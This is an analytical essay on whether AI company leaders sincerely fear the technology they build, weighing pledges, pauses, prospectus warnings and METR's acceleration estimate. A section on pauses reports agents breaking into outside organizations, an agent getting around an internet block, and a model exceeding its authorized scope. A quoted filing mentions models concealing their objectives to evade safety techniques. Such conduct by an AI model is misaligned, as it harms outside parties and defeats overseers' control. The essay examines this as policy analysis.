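A call for everyone to slow down is weaker evidence of sincere concern, because a leader with any motive could make one. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI* (2026) suggests that AI leaders may want to escape an expensive race, form a comfortable cartel with regulators on their side, head off outside regulation, or stress their importance to national security. The article still supports a slowdown, because a policy can be good even if some of its supporters are self-interested.

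The clearest test of whether leaders build because they think rivals would do so anyway, or because they accept the gamble, is how they respond when a rival slows down. Outsiders seldom get to see this, because the rival's slowdown must be verifiable and leaders can still cite other companies or China as a reason to continue. Even leaders who do slow down may just be saving money.

Rationalization is the hardest explanation to test because a leader who is rationalizing would do a weaker version of what a careful builder would do. No single act is likely to show the difference. But if a leader's reasons for building keep changing over several years while the decision to build stays the same, rationalization looks increasingly likely.

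### Weighing two acts with invented numbers

Bayes's rule shows how much an act should change an observer's mind. The observer first gives each explanation a probability, called a prior. She then estimates how likely the act would be if that explanation were true, which is called its likelihood. The new probability is:

P(explanation | act) = prior × likelihood ÷ the sum of prior × likelihood for all the explanations

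Suppose an observer is trying to identify a leader's main motive and starts by giving each of four possible motives a probability of 0.25. The leader first backs a law that would cost his company a lot of money. Later, his company drops a safety promise when its rivals catch up. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Counterfactual reasoning | Rationalization | Accepted gamble | Cheap talk |
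|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Likelihood of backing the costly law | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Probability after he backs it | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Likelihood of then dropping the promise | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Probability after both acts | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

After the leader backs the law, the probability of counterfactual reasoning is (0.25 × 0.6) ÷ (0.25 × 1.3) = 0.46, where 1.3 is the sum of the four likelihoods. The probability of cheap talk falls from 0.25 to 0.08 because a leader who doesn't believe his own warnings would rarely support such a law. Rationalization and the accepted gamble together are still as probable as counterfactual reasoning, so the observer learns more about whether the leader is sincere than about whether he is right to build.

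Dropping the promise is evidence of cheap talk, but it moves the probabilities much less than backing the law did. The observer expected it to be fairly likely under every explanation, even counterfactual reasoning, since a leader who wants to keep careless rivals from winning has a reason to drop a promise that would let them win. Backing the law was six times as likely under counterfactual reasoning as under cheap talk, while dropping the promise was only 1.6 times as likely under cheap talk as under counterfactual reasoning. It would take about four such broken promises to cancel the evidence from the law. They would also have to be independent, which they may not be, since one change of strategy might lead a company to break several promises at once.

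Keeping the promise would have been more informative. Its likelihood under each explanation is 1 minus the likelihood of dropping it, which gives 0.5 for counterfactual reasoning, 0.3 for rationalization, 0.4 for the accepted gamble and 0.2 for cheap talk. The probability of counterfactual reasoning would then have risen to 0.57, with rationalization at 0.17, the accepted gamble at 0.23 and cheap talk at 0.04.

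The result depends a lot on how much the law would hurt the leader's company. Suppose it would hurt rivals even more, so that the probability that a leader engaged in cheap talk would back it is 0.5 instead of 0.1. His support would then raise the probability of cheap talk to 0.29, and the probability of counterfactual reasoning would be only 0.35. Two observers can therefore disagree about a leader's motives because they disagree about which companies the law would hurt most.

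### Why real costs can mislead

Spending on safety is ambiguous evidence of sincere concern because it can also help a company commercially. Businesses want products that behave predictably, and many researchers prefer to work for a careful company. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has said that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. If she is right that safety helped sell Claude, some of Anthropic's spending on it would have made sense even to a leader who saw no danger. The resulting safeguards can still prevent harm, whatever the motive for funding them.

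*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) asks how easily someone could signal good intentions without acting on them, and how the signal's meaning might change once people have an incentive to fake it. A safety team may have been good evidence of concern when few customers cared whether a company had one. Once customers and lawmakers expect every AI company to have one, a company may set one up for appearances and ignore its advice. The company's response when the team recommends delaying a profitable product is better evidence.

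A warning can also be costly if it frightens investors, but the fall in chipmakers' shares in September 2026 doesn't show that the leaders who gave warnings lost anything, or that they expected to.

The cost of acting on a concern is clearest when someone gives up his own money. Alexander writes that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he quit OpenAI in 2024, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Someone who thought AI was safe would have had little reason to take that risk. His refusal is strong evidence that he believed his warnings, but weaker evidence that executives who stayed believe theirs.

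Sacrifice can't rule out rationalization, because people who deceive themselves also make sacrifices for what they believe. A founder might turn down better-paid jobs, work himself to exhaustion and give away most of his fortune because he is convinced that the world needs his company. That would show he is sincere, but his company might still be making the world more dangerous.

Even an expensive signal is weaker evidence of sincerity when the future prize is enormous. Patell and Guest call this the "power shift" problem. A state that intended to misuse powerful AI might accept the losses from restraint now, wait until it had overwhelming power and then break its word. Companies could have the same incentive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that winning the AI race would be worth $5 trillion to a company, and that looking responsible would raise its chance of winning by a tenth of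 a percentage point. That increase would be worth $5 billion, so even a leader with no fear of AI would come out ahead by giving up $3 billion to look responsible.

Patell and Guest add that intentions can change, a problem they call "type shift." A sincere leader may come to enjoy power, or someone else may replace him. A company's sacrifices five years ago are therefore weaker evidence of what it will do once it has a much more capable system.

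One answer is to remove the leader's power to make the dangerous choice, which Patell and Guest call a "foreclosure guarantee". For instance, a company might let an outside body block the release of a model. Listeners would then have less need to guess at the leader's motives. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access to a company, could not prevent the choice if they could only check the company's conduct and report on it. But they would make breaking a promise easier to detect and therefore riskier.

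### Saying in advance what would end the work

A company can use the argument about careless rivals to justify continuing in almost any circumstances. If a rival is ahead, the company can say it must catch up, and if the rival is behind, that it must protect its lead. If a rival slows down, the company can say that the rival may be cheating or that another may take its place. It can cite a frightening test result as a reason careful people should be in charge, and a reassuring one as evidence that they are doing well.

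Each of these replies might be correct. But if a leader would keep building whatever happened, an observer can't learn whether his argument is true from the fact that he keeps building. Under Bayes's rule, building would have a likelihood of 1 under every explanation, so seeing him build wouldn't change the probability of any of them. He can make the argument testable only by saying beforehand what would lead him to stop.

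OpenAI's Charter, its public statement of principles, promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, the company will "stop competing with and start assisting this project" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). A leader who builds only to keep AI away from careless developers should be willing to make that promise. But if OpenAI alone judges whether a rival is safety-conscious, it can always avoid keeping the promise by deciding that no rival qualifies.

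Amodei has promised to stop if Anthropic ceases to believe that developers can build AI safely, but a leader who was rationalizing might keep believing it whatever the evidence. A more useful promise would name an event outsiders could observe and a deadline for acting, and would let someone without shares in the company judge whether the event had occurred. For example, a company might promise to pause training within 30 days if inspectors confirmed that its three closest rivals had paused. A leader who accepted the gamble for the benefits might instead name the highest risk he would tolerate and let independent experts estimate the actual risk. Which promise a leader was willing to make could tell listeners something about his motive.

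A sincere leader could still have reasons to avoid a rigid promise. Rivals might pretend to pause to make him stop, and a threshold that seemed sensible when he wrote it might turn out to measure the wrong thing. He could require inspections to guard against a fake pause. He could also let an outside body approve changes to the threshold, and insist that any replacement be at least as demanding. A change he seeks only after the threshold would force him to stop is much more suspicious than one he made a year earlier.

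## Promises and pauses when restraint became costly

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed its open letter the same month he incorporated xAI. He gave up nothing by signing, because xAI had no model to pause, and a halt at OpenAI and Google would have helped his new company catch up. He may still have wanted the pause. By his own account he joined the race because it would go on without him, and the laboratories did carry on. But a worried man, a gambler or an opportunist could each have signed in his position, so his signature is almost no evidence of which he was.

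That July, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years, to aligning superintelligence (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). Keeping the promise would have left fewer chips for serving ChatGPT's customers and training the next model. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team responsible, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. By then the company had disbanded the team.

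The pledge was also getting easier to keep, because it covered a fixed amount of computing power while the company was growing fast. If OpenAI's total had doubled every year, an allocation that was 20% of it in 2023 would have been 5% after two years and 1.25% after four. If Fortune's unnamed sources are right, OpenAI plainly broke the pledge, which fits the cheap talk explanation. It also fits rationalization, since managers who meant the pledge could have decided each month that some product needed the chips more urgently.

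### Anthropic's promise to pause alone

Anthropic made a more demanding promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out what the company would do as its models became more dangerous. It promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its rivals did.

Amodei had to apply the policy in February 2025. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), a Spanish account based on Bloomberg's reporting, describes how safety staff warned him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to go on sale, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and he was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests, although no incident had forced him to. If the model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge, the policy would require stronger safeguards, a deliberately weakened model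 or a later release. After almost a week, the testers concluded that it was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision painful.

A year later Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A leader who builds to keep AI out of careless hands has a good reason to make that change. But Amodei says that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. If a few months does not count as a significant lead, the new policy will hardly ever require a pause.

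Anthropic nevertheless made a larger sacrifice that spring than it had in 2025. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post hostile to the company, reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that this had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The unilateral delay came at about the time Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause without its competitors. A leader who took the danger seriously but wanted to judge each case himself might act this way. The delay doesn't show that Amodei would stop development, since Anthropic could use Mythos in its own research while customers waited. The estimate of the loss is also his own, from a post defending his record.

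### Pauses after agents attacked outsiders

In the summer of 2026, one company after another disclosed that its AI had broken into other organizations during tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the cases. The table shows the pauses of that summer and autumn and what had gone wrong before each one. Reinforcement learning, in the first row, means training a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

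| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it held back | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy; its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August | Its agents broke into Hugging Face in July |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments | Claude broke into three organizations |
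| September | Meta | A Muse model | Muse broke into another company |
| September | OpenAI | All other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools | An agent in training got around an internet block |
| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests |

OpenAI described the August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), and the Press Trust of India reported the wider one in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Anthropic announced its own measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Amodei later partly blamed the incidents at Anthropic on broken training environments that the company had failed to filter out.

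Each of these pauses followed an incident or bad test results, so the pauses are weaker evidence of what the leaders believe than the delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet is. A chief executive who feared only lawsuits and angry customers would also stop a training run whose agents might attack strangers.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg does not warn of catastrophe as Amodei does, yet he also delayed a model, citing safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He used the delay to argue that companies restrain themselves without an industry-wide slowdown. If he is right about his own motives, ordinary liability is enough to cause such a delay, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses need no deeper explanation.

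OpenAI's three pauses were not equally costly. After the first, it restarted its largest run on 28 August and presented GPT-6 Astra six days later, so the pause did not keep it from an important launch. The second had no end date, and OpenAI told the Associated Press that it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The third, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, probably cost the most, because OpenAI gave up a planned release less than a week after Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5. KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised the safety concerns. But a model that exceeds its instructions is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one, and selling it could also have been expensive.

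Disclosure is another form of restraint. Anthropic announced its three break-ins on 30 July after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, though only nine days after OpenAI admitted to the attack on Hugging Face. Google reported in September, after an inquiry by The Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. By then, Hassabis had backed Amodei's call for pacing. Google disclosed these break-ins under more pressure than Anthropic faced, though the delay does not prove that Hassabis was insincere.

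### The September plan and the accord

The plan Amodei published on 12 September has three steps, and Anthropic committed to only the first, which is to host embedded evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) says they would get desks, badges, company computers, direct access to employees and the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Amodei modelled the arrangement on banking, where a regulator's supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

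In the second step, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Such coordination may break competition law, so Amodei wants the US government to grant an exemption. In the third step, democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compared to the treaties that capped American and Soviet missiles.

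Infobae objects that letting others watch is not the same as slowing down, which depends on other people. That is true, but evaluators would matter a great deal to any later agreement. A satellite can count missiles, as The New Indian Express points out, but a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Companies that want to trust one another's limits therefore need evaluators on site.

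Anthropic's June call for a coordinated slowdown had depended on the leading laboratories taking part and being able to show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he did not believe it was a genuine call to slow down and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Such a conditional offer requires nothing of the company making it until the others accept. Amodei answered part of that criticism by committing to evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

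His rivals committed to less. Altman promised to match the evaluators, and Hassabis backed the proposal. Musk wrote three words of support, which Outlook India notes did not endorse any specific policy. None of them had to slow down as a result. Within three days, Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax", and China's Global Times had described the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as Alberto reports. Both governments had rejected the parts of the plan that would have required sacrifices from the leaders who supported it.

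The New Indian Express also describes a model of a two-sided race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one case, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake. In the model, convincing the laggard that losing control would be very damaging ends this situation, but cutting its chip supply does not. Amodei writes three paragraphs about chip controls and one sentence about sharing incident data with Beijing. If the model is right, he has given most of his attention to the less useful measure, although chip controls might still gain him the time he wants.

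On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei welcomed it, saying it advocated steps similar to his evaluators. But it is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Nvidia, whose chief sees no reason to slow down, signed the same text as Anthropic, so a signature is weak evidence of what a company's leader believes. The accord would become better evidence if a company carried out an auditor's expensive recommendation.

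### How fast Anthropic was moving

While Amodei was asking the industry to slow down, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) was measuring how much his own company had sped up. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, funded by donations, that tests frontier models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

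METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that this number had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The data included three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

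| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main measurement | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5, without the newest models | 1.7 times |

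The 1.4 figure casts the most doubt on the 1.9 figure. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further doubts. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more research tasks.

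METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. On the simplest reading, the rate without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one (1 + 0.2 × 0.9). Researchers told METR that AI mostly assisted them and was not yet making important contributions on its own. In informal polls, staff thought the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave those answers very little weight.

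Anthropic's own account had been more reassuring. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In May, METR (2026) had already found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak survey of staff.

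METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). A motivated reasoner would handle an uncertain estimate near a threshold in much this way, settling on the side that requires less of them. Anthropic's public wording did match its best guess, but it left out the uncertainty.

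Outsiders know about that doubt only because Anthropic gave METR the private version, which a company that cared only about appearances would probably not have done. But Anthropic also kept the right to redact METR's report, and used that right to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Since Anthropic had both commercial and safety reasons to remove the same details, nobody can tell from the redactions which mattered more to the company.

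Investors may have liked hearing, two weeks before the listing, that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast, so publishing the estimate then was not necessarily brave. The estimate also doesn't show that Amodei ignored his own call to slow down, because METR measured a trend over the year since October 2025, and a slowdown that began in mid-September would hardly have shown up in it. Amodei had also said himself that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Given the estimate, any slowdown would have to be large to restore the earlier pace.

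### The six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next frontier model in January instead of November. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough by January.

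In the same essay he proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The table separates what Anthropic already does from what it would be required to do only if everyone else were too. It combines details from Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* and Tech Trenches.

| Subject | What Anthropic does alone | What Amodei wants the law to require |
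|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Has begun working with embedded evaluators | Evaluators at every frontier company, and mandatory tests by agencies or licensed outsiders |
| Using a new frontier model to develop the next | Waits 14 days | A wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Starting or releasing a model | Delays one pretraining run by at least six weeks | Regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risks were unacceptable |
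| Safety work | Has moved dozens of technical staff and is moving more than 100 others | Risk assessments before training or internal use |

Anthropic's 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei thinks everyone should observe. It applies only to research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt, and Anthropic decides which work falls into each category. The three unreleased models in METR's data arrived roughly six weeks apart. At that rate, the newest model would be off limits for capability research about a third of the time, while researchers kept using the previous one. This behavior is consistent with a leader who worries about careless rivals and accepts a small handicap alone but a larger one only if they share it, and also with a leader who wants credit for restraint while giving up little.

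Six weeks is a more substantial sacrifice if Anthropic's lead is only a few months, but it is small compared with METR's estimate. Even if all progress at Anthropic stopped for six weeks, a year at 1.9 times the old rate would still average about 1.7 times (1.9 × 46/52). The company would have to stop for almost 25 weeks to bring the average back to the old rate. The delay applies only to pretraining, so other work on its models can continue. It is also far shorter than the nearly three years that someone with a 25% risk and no rivals would wait in Bostrom's model. Either competition is keeping Amodei from delaying much longer, or he now thinks the risk is much lower.

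Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay happened, because only the company knew the original date and it will decide when the delay ends. But Anthropic had already told investors in its S-1, the prospectus for its share sale, that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. That disclosure weakens the claim that Anthropic invented the pause for publicity after the listing, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could also check the start date if Anthropic let them report it.

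Anthropic continued to release the products that bring in money. It released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. However, it held some newer models back from general release until it had better filters against misuse. On the day Amodei announced the delay, the shares rose 15.9% to $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, but they evidently did not treat it as a serious loss.

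This pause and the delay of Mythos are the 2026 pauses most likely to have been voluntary restraint by Anthropic. Neither proves that Amodei would hold back if it meant losing his company's lead.

### How much goes to safety

A company could do more for safety without pausing, by giving safety researchers more people and computing power. Outsiders know only a little about how much of either these researchers get. Anthropic's transfers of staff are a real sacrifice, since the first group came mainly from teams that train or run models and the second includes senior technical leaders. But the number of people moved doesn't show what share of staff work on safety. Gan finds from one frontier company's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, but that figure combines safety work with the research that makes models more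 capable.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for companies to spend at least a third of their research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Gan's model of how a company should divide its computing power starts with 5% for safety, 50% for capability research and 45% for customers. In the model, the speed of research is proportional to the square root of the computing power devoted to it. Raising safety to 20%, the proportion OpenAI once promised, by taking the extra 15 points from capability research would slow that research by about 16% at a given stage (√(35/50) ≈ 0.84).

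The extra computing power could also come from customers. Gan calculates that giving safety more of the customers' share, most of it early on, would cut a 25% chance of catastrophe to 14%. Customers would lose 11.5% of the value they would have received during the period of rapid progress, but no new capability would arrive later. These numbers come from a scenario with assumed risks, and they depend on how much safety research can achieve, which nobody knows. But if they are even roughly right, a leader can't justify refusing by saying that careless rivals would overtake his research. He would have to argue that the lost revenue would eventually make him lose the lead, or that safety researchers couldn't use the extra computing power well.

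## What leaders tell investors, courts, lawmakers and colleagues

AI leaders risk little by exaggerating in an interview, but a false statement in a share prospectus or in court can lead to lawsuits or criminal charges. In private they have less reason to impress the public, though they may still want something from the person they are writing to. If they describe the danger differently in these settings, the differences can help show what they believe.

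### Extinction as a risk factor

Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 in June 2026. It published the document on 26 October and amended it a week later. There it warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it, weaponize it or let it act with great autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that Anthropic acknowledged that this concern exists even "within our organization". Anthropic also told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

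A warning in a prospectus is weaker evidence of belief than it looks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over an important false statement or omission in the prospectus, usually without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A company can protect itself by listing every danger it can think of, which adds only a few pages.

Suppose that omitting the extinction warning gave Anthropic a one in a thousand chance of having to repay a tenth of the $81.3 billion it raised. The omission would have an expected cost of about $8 million, while including the warning costs almost nothing. Even executives who thought extinction was nonsense would have included it, especially after Amodei had put his 25% estimate on record.

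The length of the warnings doesn't show much either. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, counted about 80 pages of risk factors in the 261-page main body of Anthropic's draft, or 31%, compared with about 38 of 277 pages, or 14%, for SpaceX, which owns xAI. But Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

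But legal caution may not fully explain the warning. Wang and Soni write that few public companies, if any, have told investors that their technology could cause human extinction. A coalition of advocacy groups is also suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm, according to Moran (2026), *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. The warning that protects Anthropic from shareholders could help these groups argue that it knew about the danger. At least one investor, Byron Deeter of Bessemer Venture Partners, played the warnings down, saying that people were "just reacting to a draft", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*.

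### What Anthropic told investors it would do

Anthropic's description of its business is more revealing than its list of dangers, because investors can hold the company to it and the company must use it to explain where the money will come from. In the draft, Anthropic wrote that new models drive customers' use and therefore its revenue. It called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". Wang and Soni note that Anthropic had released a new Opus model ten days after Amodei called for pacing.

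Mowshowitz found two further commitments in the public version. By his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, and it will host embedded evaluators even if no other company does but slow down only if the whole industry does. These are his paraphrases, and he is a critic, but they fit what Amodei has said elsewhere. A leader who builds AI to keep it out of careless hands would describe his plans this way, but so would an ordinary competitor who didn't want to lose customers. The plan does make it unlikely that Anthropic secretly intends to stop on its own, since it would have had to tell investors about anything so expensive.

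Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot". He complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, and understates how much it would sacrifice for safety. If he is right about the last point, Anthropic made itself sound less principled to investors than it is, the reverse of what critics of its public warnings allege. The simplest explanation is that it was trying to appeal to each audience.

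His complaint about alignment is only partly fair. Anthropic told investors that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research", and that misbehaviour inside the company could undermine that work. It wrote that models had become better at evading some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". According to CBS, it also warned that models could pass their successors flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate". An investor who read these passages together would learn that Anthropic is relying on its models to make the next ones safe, though it may not be able to check the models doing that work.

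Anthropic was vaguer about the cost of safety. It called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns uncertain, and did not disclose how much it spends. In September it had said that safety received about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. That is far below the third of research budgets that Bengio and his colleagues wanted, although one week's computing power is not equivalent to a budget. Anthropic also wrote that it believes "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI, so it expects some of this spending to pay for itself.

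The filing also contains figures for what a pause would cost. By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That $69.8 billion is slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. The Straits Times reports that the company must pay some suppliers even for computing power it doesn't use.

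But Anthropic also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, and expected about $79.4 billion from the share sale. Together these would cover the first year's payments three times over, so the company could afford to hold back a model for several months. A halt of several years would be harder to afford, because most of the $895.4 billion falls due later and customers would be leaving in the meantime.

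### The paragraph Anthropic added in November

Anthropic added the most informative passage to the October version in its amendment of 2 November. It told investors that it had previously been slow to notice a substantial speed-up in its research, and might be again. It also said that, based on internal measurements and what it expected of its next models, it could soon reach the threshold its safety policy sets for dramatic AI-driven acceleration. It did not think any existing model had crossed the threshold, but was still evaluating the data. 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese report, reproduces the passage.

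In August Anthropic assured the public that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. It later gave investors a much less reassuring account. By then the evidence had changed, and so had the penalty for omitting it. METR published its own estimate three days after the amendment. Anthropic had already seen METR's report, so it knew that anyone buying shares would soon be able to compare the two documents.

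凤凰网 points out that sceptics will say a prospectus is also an advertisement, and that a model about to improve itself sounds valuable. That could explain why Anthropic said the threshold was near, but not why a company that sells itself as careful would admit to missing its own acceleration. Fear of lawsuits explains the admission better, and makes it more believable than the August statement.

Anthropic also wrote that it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely on its own without effective human oversight, even if that became possible. It said it was considering a policy change to guarantee this, which leaves it free to decide against the change. A company could also keep people in charge while AI does nearly all of the work.

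On the day of the listing, Amodei went further than the prospectus. He promised that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it took to be confident they were safe, and would not bend to "business or political pressure", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. He did not make the promise conditional on what rivals did. Investors can also sue over false statements made outside a prospectus, but American courts tend to dismiss claims based on vague promises. Since Anthropic decides when it is confident, a breach of this promise would be hard to prove. The delay he announced eleven days later fits the promise, but it was not news to investors.

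What Anthropic told investors suggests, on the whole, that it builds frontier systems because of its rivals. The company says it must keep up in the race and can slow it only together with others. These statements are poor evidence that the danger is mere sales talk, because Anthropic repeated its warnings where exaggeration could cost it money. Its executives may still be rationalizing, since they would have signed the same document if they had talked themselves into this reasoning.

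### OpenAI's unpublished prospectus

OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft S-1 on 8 June 2026, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*, and has not published it. Outsiders therefore cannot yet compare Altman's statements about extinction with what his lawyers would approve for shareholders.

OpenAI's leaders have given different reasons for waiting to go public. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reports that the company was putting safety first when Altman ruled out a 2026 listing. Brockman told a business audience at a Wall Street Journal conference that OpenAI would list when the time was right and that he had "never felt more confident in what we're doing". Ryan's *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* reports that the company is preparing to list in 2027.

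The two accounts can both be true, but companies also had a market reason to wait, unrelated to safety. Taube reports in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic and Oura Have Delayed Their IPOs* that Reena Aggarwal of Georgetown University blamed volatile prices and high interest rates for a run of postponed technology listings. Oura, which makes smart rings, also postponed its listing, so OpenAI's delay is weak evidence of worry about catastrophe.

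### What the founders wrote to one another

Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, claiming that they had abandoned the nonprofit mission he had funded. The lawsuit made private messages public, and OpenAI published others in its defence. The founding email of 2015 was about getting ahead of Google, and the messages from 2017 and 2018 were mostly about control and money.

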